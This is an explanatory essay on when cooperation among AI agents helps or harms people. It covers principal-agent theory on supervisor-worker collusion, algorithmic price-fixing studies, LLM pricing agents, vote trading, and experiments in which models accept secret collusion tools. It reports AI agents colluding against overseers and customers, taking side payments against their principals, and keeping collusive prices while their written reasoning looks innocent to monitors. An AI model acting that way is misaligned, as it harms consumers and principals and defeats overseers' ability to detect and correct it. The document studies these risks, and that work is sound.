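The findings about people only partly apply to AI agents. The trust surveys are perhaps the least useful, because they describe people who act for themselves. Two people who trust each other enough to trade both benefit, but trust between two AI agents benefits people only if the agents are working for them.

The main result of the bribery experiment probably carries over better. The researchers had predicted from the payoffs that powerful leaders would reduce contributions, since a small bribe from every player is worth more to a leader than a share of the pool. An AI agent that pursued its own reward would face the same incentive. Other results depended on the players' backgrounds, with leaders who had grown up in more corrupt countries somewhat more willing to accept bribes. AI agents have no upbringing, though the text they learn from might have a similar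 influence.

It is harder to say whether AI agents would also find small-scale cooperation easier. Like the short program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, copies of one model might work more easily with each other than with people or other models. But agents that can inspect each other's code or negotiate with thousands of strangers at once might reach large bargains that people cannot. AI agents could also change much faster than human societies. German club life developed over decades, whereas a developer can alter every copy of a model with one update, which would leave institutions little time to respond.

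Researchers can at least choose the settings in which they test and train AI agents. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) is a benchmark adapted from the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances. To make skilled play benefit everyone, it changes the original rules so that the best joint outcomes involve little betrayal and few deals at other players' expense. An agent that does well on the benchmark has shown that it can cooperate when the rules favour the common good, but the rules in markets and governments will not always do so.

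## How does the answer depend on whether agents serve their principals?

When AI agents cooperate, their gains reach people only if the agents work for people. A simple rule, which is an illustration and not a result from the literature, keeps those gains separate from the effects on everyone else:

change in human welfare = *a* × *G* − *X*

*G* is the cooperating agents' joint gain, and *a* is the share of it, from 0 to 1, that reaches their principals. *X* is the loss to everyone else, including the principals of misaligned agents. If everyone else gains on balance, *X* is negative.

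Suppose two aligned agents make a deal worth 4, all of which goes to their principals, and outsiders lose 1. People are then better off by 3. If the agents are misaligned, none of their gain reaches a principal, so *a* is 0. Suppose people lose 6 when these agents cooperate. If *p* is the chance that the agents are aligned, the expected effect of promoting cooperation is 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds.

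This break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. If cooperation among misaligned agents left people worse off by 60, promoting cooperation would be worthwhile only if the chance of alignment were above 95 per cent. The good that two aligned agents can do by bargaining better is limited, while misaligned systems that combine against people might do enormous harm. Someone who takes that possibility seriously would want to be very confident of alignment before promoting cooperation.

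Better cooperation might also stop misaligned systems from fighting each other. If a fight was otherwise certain to happen and would have done people 8 units of harm, *X* is 6 − 8, or −2, and promoting cooperation helps people whatever the chance of alignment. If the fight had only an even chance of happening, cooperation prevents 4 units of harm on average, *X* is 2, and the break-even chance of alignment is 40 per cent. So two people who agree on the chance of alignment can still disagree about promoting cooperation if they have different views on how often misaligned systems would otherwise fight and how much those fights would harm people.

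The rule describes the effect of cooperation, not of research on cooperation. If the agents would have cooperated anyway, the research makes no difference to people, whether the cooperation helps or harms them.

### Loyal agents, disloyal agents and mixtures

"Aligned" and "misaligned" are too coarse for most groups of agents. The table sets out five cases.

| Whom the agents serve | *a* | Effect of more cooperation on people |
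|---|---|---|
| Each serves its own principal | Near 1 | Good, unless outsiders lose more than the principals gain |
| Some serve their principals and others do not | Between 0 and 1 | Good for the principals of loyal agents, often at the expense of the other principals |
| All are misaligned, with different goals | 0 | Bad, unless it spares people something worse, such as a fight |
| All are misaligned, with a shared goal | 0 | Bad if they act together more effectively, but they have little left to negotiate |
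| Each serves a principal who wants to harm others | Near 1 | Bad if the victims lose more than the principals gain |

**Each agent serves its own principal.** One example is the diners' assistants that agree to hold only one restaurant booking each. Their principals and the restaurants both gain, so *X* is negative. Pricing agents that cooperate to keep prices high also serve their principals, but the principals' customers pay more.

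Even a loyal agent may not pass all of its gains on to its principal, because instructions leave much out. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) considers a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. An agent that tries hard to do what the user wants could still make deals the user would have refused.

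**Only some agents are loyal.** Suppose a buyer values a machine at $10,000 and the seller can make it for $6,000. Any price in between would benefit both, for a total gain of $4,000. The seller's agent is loyal, but the buyer's agent wants computing time for its own purposes. The two agents agree on a price of $12,000, and the seller's agent gives the buyer's agent $1,000 worth of computing time in return.

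The seller is now $5,000 better off and the buyer's agent has gained $1,000, so *G* is $6,000 and *a* is five sixths. The buyer has paid $2,000 more than the machine is worth to him, so *X* is $2,000. People still gain $3,000 in total, because the machine is worth more to the buyer than it cost to make. But the buyer would have been better off with no deal, and the total doesn't show this. The example also shows that one disloyal agent is enough for a corrupt deal, and that a loyal agent on the other side has reason to go along with it.

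**Misaligned agents with different goals** have something to gain from a deal, but each may also have reason to betray the other. Suppose two systems are each hiding something from their developers, and each could win more freedom by exposing the other. They are like the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, and people are like the police. Skill at making binding promises matters most in this case, because without it the two may never protect each other.

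**Misaligned agents share a goal.** This case could be common because AI systems are easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues point out that copying lets a developer spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances. If all the copies have the same goal, they don't need to bargain or guard against betrayal, so research on those skills does little to help them. Research on communication might still make them more effective, because agents with the same goal can fail if they communicate poorly.

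Copies of one model don't necessarily share a goal, though. If each copy wants a high score for itself, each wants a different outcome, and they may be rivals, like two people who both want the last concert ticket. Better bargaining would then matter to them as much as to any other misaligned agents with different goals.

**Loyal agents can serve harmful principals.** Suppose an extortion ring uses agents that serve it perfectly. If the ring gains 4 and its victims lose 10, people are worse off by 6, as much as in the example with misaligned agents. Some people would not count the ring's takings as a benefit, which would make the loss 10. Alignment does harm in this case because a disloyal agent might have bungled the job or warned the police. A funder therefore needs to consider the chance that agents are aligned with principals whose gains outweigh the harm to others, not just the chance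 that agents are aligned with their principals.

### The supervisor and the worker

Economists have studied disloyal agents for decades, mostly in firms. Some have studied deals that two people hide from the principal they both answer to. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives the example of a worker who makes parts, some of which are faulty. The factory owner sees only that the parts have arrived, so she hires a supervisor, who checks a sample and reports how many faults he found.

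If the supervisor and the worker cannot make private deals, the owner's problem is easy. She pays the supervisor a fixed wage, so he has no reason to lie. She pays the worker less for every fault the supervisor reports, which gives the worker good reason to be careful.

A secret deal ruins this arrangement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reported fault costs the worker $10. The worker can pay the supervisor $5 to leave a fault out of the report, and both come out $5 ahead. The owner could offer the supervisor a bounty for each fault he reports, but no bounty solves the problem:

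- Below $10, the worker can still outbid the owner.
- At exactly $10, the two together receive the same amount whatever the supervisor reports, so they can agree in advance that the worker will take it easy and they will share the money.
- Above $10, they earn more together if the worker makes more faulty parts.

Tirole shows that no payment based on the reports can get the worker to make an effort in this example, so the owner would do better not to hire the supervisor.

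The result is this stark because the owner sees only the delivery. If she could also see something related to quality, such as customer complaints, she could make the supervisor's pay depend on it. He would then have a reason to press the worker to be careful.

The version that Tirole published a year later (Tirole, 1986) has a milder result. In this model, the supervisor sometimes finds evidence of how productive the worker is. The owner can design the supervisor's and worker's pay so that they have no reason to hide this evidence, but Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, explains that the possibility of a private deal between them still leaves her worse off than if she could forbid one. She may even prefer to ignore the supervisor and run the factory by rigid rules.

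A supervisor can also help the worker without falsifying anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) also considers a deal in which the worker pays the supervisor beforehand to stop monitoring, so the owner has no false report to discover.

In practice, supervisors seldom take cash, because it leaves evidence. Tirole thinks they are usually rewarded in other ways. Workers may spare a lenient foreman strikes and complaints, for example, and defence contractors may hire officials who once dealt with them. No court would enforce such bargains, so they depend mainly on long relationships in which each side can return or withdraw favours. The worker can also reward the supervisor's loyalty more easily than the owner can. He knows how hard he worked, so he can tell whether the supervisor covered for him, while the owner can hardly tell whether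 the supervisor was honest with her.

If the supervisor and the worker were AI agents, *a* would be 0 because none of their gain would reach the owner. Her loss would be part of *X*.

### When a private deal helps the employer

Private deals between employees can also benefit their employer. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, and Itoh (1990), in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing*, studied agents who work side by side for the same principal. Whether a deal helps the principal depends on what the agents can observe about each other.

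Consider two salespeople who each earn a 20 per cent commission on their own sales. Their employer sees the sales but not how hard either works. Suppose first that the salespeople can't see each other's effort either. They dislike risk, so they privately agree to pool their commissions and split the total equally. Each now keeps only 10 cents of every extra dollar of sales, and both work less. Itoh shows that such a deal never benefits the employer and can hurt her. If she wanted the salespeople to insure each other, she could have written that into their contracts.

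The result can change if each salesperson can see how hard the other is working. Suppose luck independently raises or lowers each person's sales by $1,000 with equal probability. With a 20 per cent commission on their own sales, each person's pay goes up or down by $200. The employer then switches to paying each of them 10 per cent of their combined sales. Half the time, one person's good luck cancels out the other's bad luck, and luck doesn't affect their pay. The variance of each person's pay, a standard measure of risk, falls by half.

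Under the new contract, each salesperson again keeps only 10 cents of an extra dollar, but the colleague receives another 10, so the pair still earns 20. Each has less reason to work hard on their own, but if they can watch each other and keep their promises, they are better off agreeing to work as hard as before. Their income is also steadier, and people who dislike risk will accept lower average pay in return, so the employer gets the same effort for less money. She benefits because the salespeople can make a deal about effort, which she cannot see.

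This stops working if the two salespeople have the same luck, for instance because the weather affects both their sales. Pooling then does little to steady their incomes. The employer can also do better by paying each salesperson according to how their sales compare with the other's. The effect of the weather cancels out, so she can judge effort more accurately. A private deal would undermine this, because both salespeople could work less without changing the comparison.

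Holmström and Milgrom found that letting two agents make private deals with each other makes their principal better off if the correlation between the agents' luck is below a cut-off, and worse off if it is above.

Itoh extends the argument to agents who can help with each other's tasks. Private deals then give the employer less control over who does what, because the agents divide the work to suit themselves. She loses little if they are similar in how much they dislike risk and how hard they find the work, since they then choose roughly the division she would have wanted. Under some further conditions, including that the agents' luck is independent, she needs to know only their joint result and can do without a supervisor to tell her how each of them performed.

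These results assume that the agents always keep their promises to each other. Itoh admits that this is extreme, but he thinks it is no more extreme than the usual assumption that people keep promises only when it is in their interest. A repeated relationship would fall in between, but he chose the simpler model because repetition is complicated to model.

Itoh also assumes that the employer does not ask the salespeople to report on each other, even though they can see each other's effort. This assumption matters more for AI. If the salespeople could not make private deals, a well-designed reporting scheme could give the employer the best result possible, better than the teamwork in the example. Itoh leaves such schemes out because effort is often too hard to describe in a contract, so he shows only that private deals can beat ordinary pay. He also points out that if the salespeople can make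 deals, asking for reports gains the employer nothing, because they will agree on what to say.

### How far AI agents resemble employees

Kolt thinks principal-agent theory is a good guide to the problems AI agents raise. The agents may know things their users don't, use their discretion badly, or serve somebody else. He is less confident about the usual solutions, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that act very fast, in very large numbers, and for reasons people cannot interpret.

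Tirole's model of the supervisor probably applies best to AI systems. A developer who has one model check another's code is relying on a supervisor that has information she lacks. The models could collude without money by approving each other's work. The problem could also arise in training if a model's reward depends on grades from a second model. The grades then have the same role as the fault reports, and the developer learns little from them if the two models cooperate.

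AI developers have some options that factory owners lack. They can erase an agent's memory between tasks, which prevents the long relationships that sustain collusion among people. They can read the messages that agents send, and they can put the same supervisor through the same situation a thousand times with small changes to see what affects its report. But copies of a model may not need a shared history, because a copy that expects the other to reason exactly as it does might cooperate the first time they meet, as the short program does with its double. Tirole cites the anonymous reviewing of journal articles as an example of a one-off relationship that discourages collusion, but keeping relationships one-off may be weaker protection against AI systems that can recognise or predict their own copies.

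The more hopeful results are harder to apply to AI agents. The employer saved money because the salespeople disliked risk and would accept less pay for a steadier income. An AI agent that is indifferent to risk doesn't need compensation for bearing it, so the employer would save nothing. Some AI agents may be risk-averse, but we shouldn't assume this just because people are. AI agents can still help their principal by dividing up work or catching each other's mistakes. If they are loyal to the same principal, she has no incentive problem to solve, and their private deals are a form of teamwork.

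Copies of one model also meet one of the conditions for beneficial deals but probably not another. Because they are so alike, they should agree easily on how to divide the work. But they are also likely to fail at the same tasks for the same reasons, like two salespeople whose sales depend on the same weather. An employer learns most from comparing her agents when their failures are linked in this way, and that is also when a private deal between them harms her most.

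A more basic difference is that an employer has to take her employees' wishes as given and design their pay around them, while an AI developer can try to shape what the agent wants, which in terms of the rule means trying to raise *a* directly. If she could do this reliably, she would have little need for the theory of side deals in managing agents that all work for her. Until then, she is in much the same position as the factory owner, except that she has better tools for inspecting her agents and they are less familiar than human employees.

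None of these models is much help in judging how cooperation affects outsiders, because they measure success by the principal's payoff. Itoh explicitly treats what is good for the employer as what is good for the organisation as a whole. If the two salespeople work hard together to sell insurance that their customers don't need, their employer gains and this counts as beneficial cooperation in the model, which leaves out the customers' losses.

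## When do loyal AI delegates harm outsiders by cooperating?

When loyal pricing agents keep prices high together, their principals gain at the expense of customers. To see by how much, suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm has an AI agent that chooses how much to sell and tries only to maximise that firm's profit.

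If the agents compete, each chooses the most profitable quantity for its own firm, which is (12 − *q*)/2 when the other firm sells *q* units. Both agents can do this at once only if each firm sells 4 units, so the firms sell 8 units in total at $4 each. If the agents cooperate and act like a single seller, the firms sell 6 units in total at $6 each.

| | Competing | Colluding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
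| Units sold | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Price | $4 | $6 | +$2 |
| Firms' profits | $32 | $36 | +$4 |
| Consumer surplus | $32 | $18 | −$14 |
| Total | $64 | $54 | −$10 |

Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they did pay. Collusion costs buyers $12 in higher prices on the 6 units they still buy, and another $2 of surplus on the 2 units they no longer buy. The firms collect the $12 but lose the $8 they used to earn on those 2 units, so they end up $4 ahead. Total surplus falls by $10 because the firms stop selling 2 units that cost nothing to make and were worth about $5 each to buyers.

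In the rule for human welfare, *a* is 1, *G* is 4 and *X* is 14. The agents already pass their whole gain to their principals, so making them more loyal would not help the buyers.

The buyers' main protection is that each firm is tempted to cheat. If the firms split the 6 units equally, each earns $18. Either could earn $20.25 by selling 4.5 units instead, but this would lower the price to $4.50 and the other firm's profit to $13.50. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though, the firms can keep colluding if cheating leads both to compete in every later period, earning $16 each. Colluding is then more profitable than cheating whenever γ, the value now of a dollar one period later, is above about 0.53.

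Software that changes prices every few minutes weakens this protection. The next period is so close that γ is almost 1, and a firm that cheats profits only until its rival's software reacts. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) gives this as a reason to expect pricing algorithms to help firms collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists other conditions that make collusion stable, including a small number of firms that can observe each other and high barriers to newcomers.

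### How algorithms learn to punish price cuts

Firms can collude without an agreement if each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would discover this on their own. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation.

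In their main experiment, two programs each chose among 15 prices, and each could see only what both had charged in the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. A program kept an estimate of long-run profit for each combination and updated it after every period:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × (profit this period + γ × best estimate in the new situation)

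Here *w* is the weight on new experience. The programs usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random price, doing so less often over time. They had no instruction to collude, no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0 per cent is the profit under competition and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. The programs reached between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning settings.

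High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would raise their profits. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both respond as they had learned to. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off as a result.

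Two further tests support the view that punishment kept prices high. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a price cut, and their prices were close to competitive levels. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also competed much harder.

The return to high prices mattered as much as the punishment. A program that experiments will sometimes cut its price by accident, and if every cut led to a permanent price war, the two programs would soon be stuck in one. Instead, they learned to raise their prices again after a punishment. Such forgiveness is usually welcome in a cooperative agent, but in this market it hurts customers by keeping prices high.

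Adding competitors reduced collusion but did not end it. Profits reached 64 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with three firms, and 56 per cent with four. In older laboratory experiments, human sellers who could not communicate rarely colluded in groups of three and almost never in groups of four. In some newer experiments, however, people colluded about as well as the algorithms.

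With typical settings, the programs' behaviour took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 19 months if prices change every minute and 97 years if they change every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program set prices at random while it learned. Calvano and colleagues describe their experiment as a proof of concept and leave open how long learning would take in practice.

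### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must disclose their prices, so researchers and rival stations can follow them closely.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

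Stations that buy new software may also be better run, which could raise their profits even without the software. To account for this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. They used the brand's share because its headquarters may help stations pay for new technology, whatever their individual circumstances.

Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher if all the stations had adopted than if none had. These figures replace those in a working paper by Assad and colleagues (2020), which were 9 per cent for stations with competitors and 28 per cent for markets with two stations.

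Stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software, and in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. This is hard to explain if the software just helps a station understand its customers, because a station without competitors should benefit from that too. Once every station in a market had adopted it, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase, which is roughly how they would behave if they were punishing price cuts.

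This evidence is indirect. The researchers inferred who had the software, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company broke the rules. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. If rivals share a supplier, its program could coordinate their prices directly, without them having to learn how the others respond. Plaintiffs in more than 20 American lawsuits accused the software company RealPage of helping landlords coordinate rents in this way.

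### Language models that set prices

Language models start out having already read a great deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents' instructions were to maximise profit and did not mention collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that the agents kept prices above the competitive level if they could write notes to themselves between rounds, while weaker models had trouble doing so. Lin and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in agents that decided how much to produce and how to divide up markets.

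The 2026 paper adds experiments with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, starting close to the competitive price. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each version 20 times. In the table, a profit gain of 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

| Instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
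|---|---|---|
| (Competitive benchmark) | $1.47 | 0 |
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| (Monopoly benchmark) | $1.93 | 1 |

The agents, whose only instruction was to maximise profit, got almost halfway to monopoly profits in 300 rounds. The Q-learning programs got closer but took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

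The result for agents told to avoid collusion is harder to interpret. Their customers paid nearly the monopoly price, yet the firms earned little more than they would have by competing, and the difference was within the margin of error. This looks more like incompetence than collusion, and the paper describes these agents as less rational. A larger model, GPT-5.4, responded better to the same kind of instruction, so the finding that agents collude even against orders may apply mainly to weak models. It is more worrying that agents keep prices high when nobody mentions collusion, because a firm could get this result with an ordinary instruction.

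A firm might not know that its agent was colluding. The researchers altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive, and its profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78. They asked a language model to judge from the agents' written reasoning how likely they were to be colluding. Its average estimate stayed between 32 and 34 per cent across that range, and a wider panel of models did no better. This is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, since changing a model's internal activity may disconnect what it writes from what it does. But it shows that agents can charge very high prices while their written reasoning looks innocent.

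Agents can collude more easily when they can message each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines and try to end the year with as much money as possible. In a test from early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors, and they agreed. Every agent was following its instructions, and the simulated customers paid more. Unlike silent collusion, such an agreement at least leaves messages that an investigator could find.

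### Do the results apply to real markets?

All these results except the German ones come from simplified markets. Real firms face uncertain demand, different costs, new competitors, regulators and damage to their reputations. Language models' training data probably also includes descriptions of the textbook market that researchers use to test them, so the models may be solving a familiar exercise. An agent that colludes with one copy of itself for 300 rounds might not collude in an online marketplace with hundreds of sellers.

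*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* offers two main replies. One is that the objection would count against any simulation. In a real market nobody knows exactly how much customers would buy at each price, so nobody can calculate how far profits are above the competitive level. The paper argues that if we reject simulations as well, we have no way to oversee these markets. This is a fair reason to keep running simulations, but not a reason to think their results carry over to real markets. The argument also overstates the problem, since Assad and colleagues learned a good deal from real margins without knowing the competitive price.

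The other reply is that simple markets may make collusion look harder than it is. Real firms often face the same few competitors for years, and demand follows predictable seasons, both of which help people collude. This is plausible for some markets, but the obstacles to collusion that the objection raises are just as real.

Calvano and colleagues tested a few complications, which reduced collusion much less than one might have hoped. Without them, profits were 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. That figure fell to 80 per cent when demand varied at random, to 70 per cent when the variation was larger, and to 71 per cent when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's.

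The German study is the best answer to the objection, because real customers paid the higher prices. But collusion is unusually easy for petrol stations, because they sell almost the same thing, have few local rivals, and can see each other's prices immediately. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for markets with a few sellers and public prices, but much weaker for markets with many sellers or privately negotiated prices.

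The proposal in the 2026 paper would require AI agents to pass tests of their actual pricing behavior before firms could use them to make market decisions. If collusion turns out to be rare outside concentrated markets, requiring these tests in every market would impose costs on many firms for little benefit.

### Blacklists and traded votes

Firms can also cooperate in ways that hurt workers or reduce variety. In 2025, according to Idowu and colleagues, the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing not to hire each other's employees, sharing commercially sensitive information and dividing up territories. Agreements not to hire a rival's staff keep wages down, much as price-fixing keeps prices up. Before 2012, the three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans, and introduced budget brands only when a fourth company entered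 the market. An investigator who looked only for matching prices could miss both cases.

Shared blacklists do a different kind of harm, because they spread one agent's mistake to all the others. Suppose ten landlords use AI agents to screen tenants, and each agent has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a particular good tenant. If the agents judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they share a list and each trusts the others' entries, the chance rises to one in five, because a mistake by the first agent she applies to shuts her out everywhere.

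Each landlord still has good reason to use the list, since it saves the cost of checking and keeps out some bad tenants. Good tenants may benefit too, if fewer unpaid rents lead to lower rents. But someone listed by mistake has no part in the arrangement and may never learn that it exists. Copies of one model could do similar damage without sharing any information, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

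AI agents can also cooperate at someone else's expense by trading votes. Suppose three people own flats in the same building, split all costs equally and have AI agents that vote for them. The first owner wants a roof terrace that costs 9 and is worth 7 to her and nothing to the others. The second wants a garden studio that costs 9 and is worth 7 to him and nothing to the others. If each agent votes only for projects that benefit its owner, both projects lose by two votes to one.

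The first two agents can agree to vote for each other's projects. Each of their owners then receives 7 and pays 6, for a gain of 1, while the third owner pays 6 and gets nothing, so the three together lose 4. If each project had been worth 10 to the owner who wanted it, the same trade would have gained the three 2 in total, though the third owner would still have lost 6.

People trade votes too, but finding good trades takes time when there are hundreds of voters and dozens of decisions. AI delegates acting for shareholders or members of an association, for example, could search the possibilities quickly and find more trades, both useful and harmful. Anyone whose agent was slow to find partners would often be in the third owner's position.

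### People without a capable delegate

Cooperation can exclude people even if nobody wants it to. Suppose patients cancel ten of a clinic's 100 weekly appointments, and the clinic gives these to people who phone that morning. Then some patients get AI agents that swap appointments with one another. A patient who can't come on Tuesday no longer cancels, because her agent finds someone to trade with. Both patients are better off, but the ten appointments never go back to the clinic, so people who phone find nothing available.

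The damage may grow as more people get agents. Kolt expects consumers to use AI agents to negotiate health insurance. Suppose an insurer has to collect $100 per customer on average, and customers with capable agents negotiate their premium down to $90. If half the customers have such agents, the insurer must charge the other half $110. If three quarters have them, the rest must pay $130. The people without capable agents are likely to be those who could least afford one or didn't know they needed one. Like some owners of the weaker agents in Project Deal, they might not notice they were getting a worse deal.

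Copyright may be an early example. AI companies have signed about 280 licensing deals with rights holders to train models on books, news and music, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million. A large publisher can pay lawyers to negotiate, but an individual illustrator usually can't, and a developer has little reason to negotiate over a handful of drawings. Jurcys and Fenwick note fears that rules requiring AI companies to disclose their training data will mostly help large rights holders and leave individual creators out.

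One proposal is to give creators AI agents that would negotiate access, credit and payment for them. If negotiating cost almost nothing, a deal over a handful of drawings could be worth making. The proposal's backers also expect agents in such a market to collude at times, so they want people and institutions to supervise it. For instance, if creators' agents agreed on a high minimum fee, they might help those creators but price out small AI developers.

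Giving everyone a capable delegate would solve the clinic's problem, since everybody could join the exchange. It would help less against the two colluding firms, because a buyer's agent looking for a better price would find that both charge $6.

The buyers' agents could arrange something better than competition, but only if they acted together and bargained with the firms as a group. The product costs nothing to make, so the ideal is to supply all 12 units that anyone wants and have the buyers pay the firms a lump sum. This would create $72 of value in total, compared with $64 under competition and $54 under collusion.

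But buyers could still be worse off than if the firms had never learned to cooperate. If talks fail, the firms will go on colluding, which gives them $36 and buyers $18. An agreement adds $18 to the total. If the two sides split that gain equally, the firms get $45 and buyers get $27, less than the $32 buyers got under competition. Bringing everyone into the negotiations gets rid of the waste, but the firms' ability to collude still improves their bargaining position.

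### When outsiders gain

When agents cooperate, they do less of what harms one another. Rival firms harm each other by selling more, which is good for buyers, so buyers lose when the firms cooperate. People can also harm each other by polluting or crowding the roads. This usually harms outsiders too, in which case they gain if the agents agree to do less of it.

Collusion between the two firms would do some good if their product were dirty enough. Suppose each unit causes *h* dollars of pollution damage to the neighbours. By selling 2 fewer units, the firms spare the neighbours 2*h* dollars. If *h* is above 5, this saving exceeds the $10 total loss from collusion. If *h* is above 7, outsiders as a whole gain, because the neighbours save more than the $14 that buyers lose whatever the value of *h*. An agreement to install filters would usually be a better way to help the neighbours, since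 it would reduce pollution without necessarily reducing sales.

Even an agreement on prices can be good for buyers when the firms sell products that people use together, as Augustin Cournot showed in 1838. Suppose one firm sells a camera and another sells the only lens that fits it. Both products cost nothing to make, and the number of sets people buy is 12 minus the combined price in dollars. If the firms set their prices separately, each charges $4, and people buy 4 sets at $8. Neither firm takes into account that raising its price reduces the other's sales. If they set prices together, they charge $6 for the set and sell 6 sets.

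The firms' profits rise from $32 to $36, as in the first example. But here consumer surplus also rises, from $8 to $18, so buyers gain $10 instead of losing $14. Someone who knew only that two pricing agents had made an agreement worth $4 to their owners could not tell whether it helped or hurt customers. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy penalties for all coordination would also discourage the useful kind.

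In traffic, outsiders can gain more than the people who cooperate. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel to a city each morning. The side road always takes 40 minutes, and the main road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. If all the drivers choose for themselves, they all take the main road, and it takes 40 minutes too. Now suppose half of them have AI agents that agree to send 1,000 of their cars along the side road each day, taking turns. The main road then takes 30 minutes. Drivers with agents take each road on half the days, so they save 5 minutes a day on average. Drivers without agents save 10 minutes every day, so each of them has some reason to stay out of the agreement.

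## Do present AI agents cooperate when they should not?

When pricing agents collude, they at least raise profits for the firms they work for. But in experiments outside markets, some AI agents have helped each other against the wishes of the user who gave them their task. Others have cooperated too little and used up a resource they all needed.

### Offers of a secret advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether language models would collude if they could refuse without penalty. Four agents played a game, and the researchers offered one of them a tool that it could share with one partner. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the two got the tool only if the partner also agreed.

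The researchers offered one tool that let the partners message each other privately and another that gave strategic hints, such as advice to leave the partner's bluffs alone and challenge other players instead.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 often mentioned the unfairness when it explained its choices, but accepted because the tool would help it win. Claude also mentioned the unfairness often, and refused because of it.

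Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models keep playing with the tools. In one game, Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge is more likely to be eliminated. Partners with a private channel challenged 31 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent without one, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. About 80 per cent of their messages revealed the cards they held, and 74 per cent contained a promise not to challenge.

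In the other game, Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. They can also freeze a neighbour for five turns. Once two players had a secret tool, the others almost stopped cleaning and their scores largely levelled off. Zeng and Rudzicz measured equality on a scale where 1 means everyone has the same score. The figure would be 0.5 if two of the four players split all the points equally. Equality was 0.94 without the tools, 0.79 with the hints and 0.67 with the private channel.

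These games are weak evidence of how the models would treat people. The losers were other AI agents, and bluffing is part of the rules of Liar's Bar. The agents were also told to maximise their survival and points, so an agent that accepted the hints or the private channel was following its instructions, much as the pricing agents were. When the researchers removed those instructions, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 24 per cent. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and the eight models the researchers ran on their own computers behaved as before.

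Some models may also have thought the tool was a legitimate part of the game, because the game's designer offered it. When the researchers left the designer out, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel about half the time and the small model Qwen2.5-7B never did. The other eight models that had accepted it before still did at least 96 per cent of the time.

### The same offer in other words

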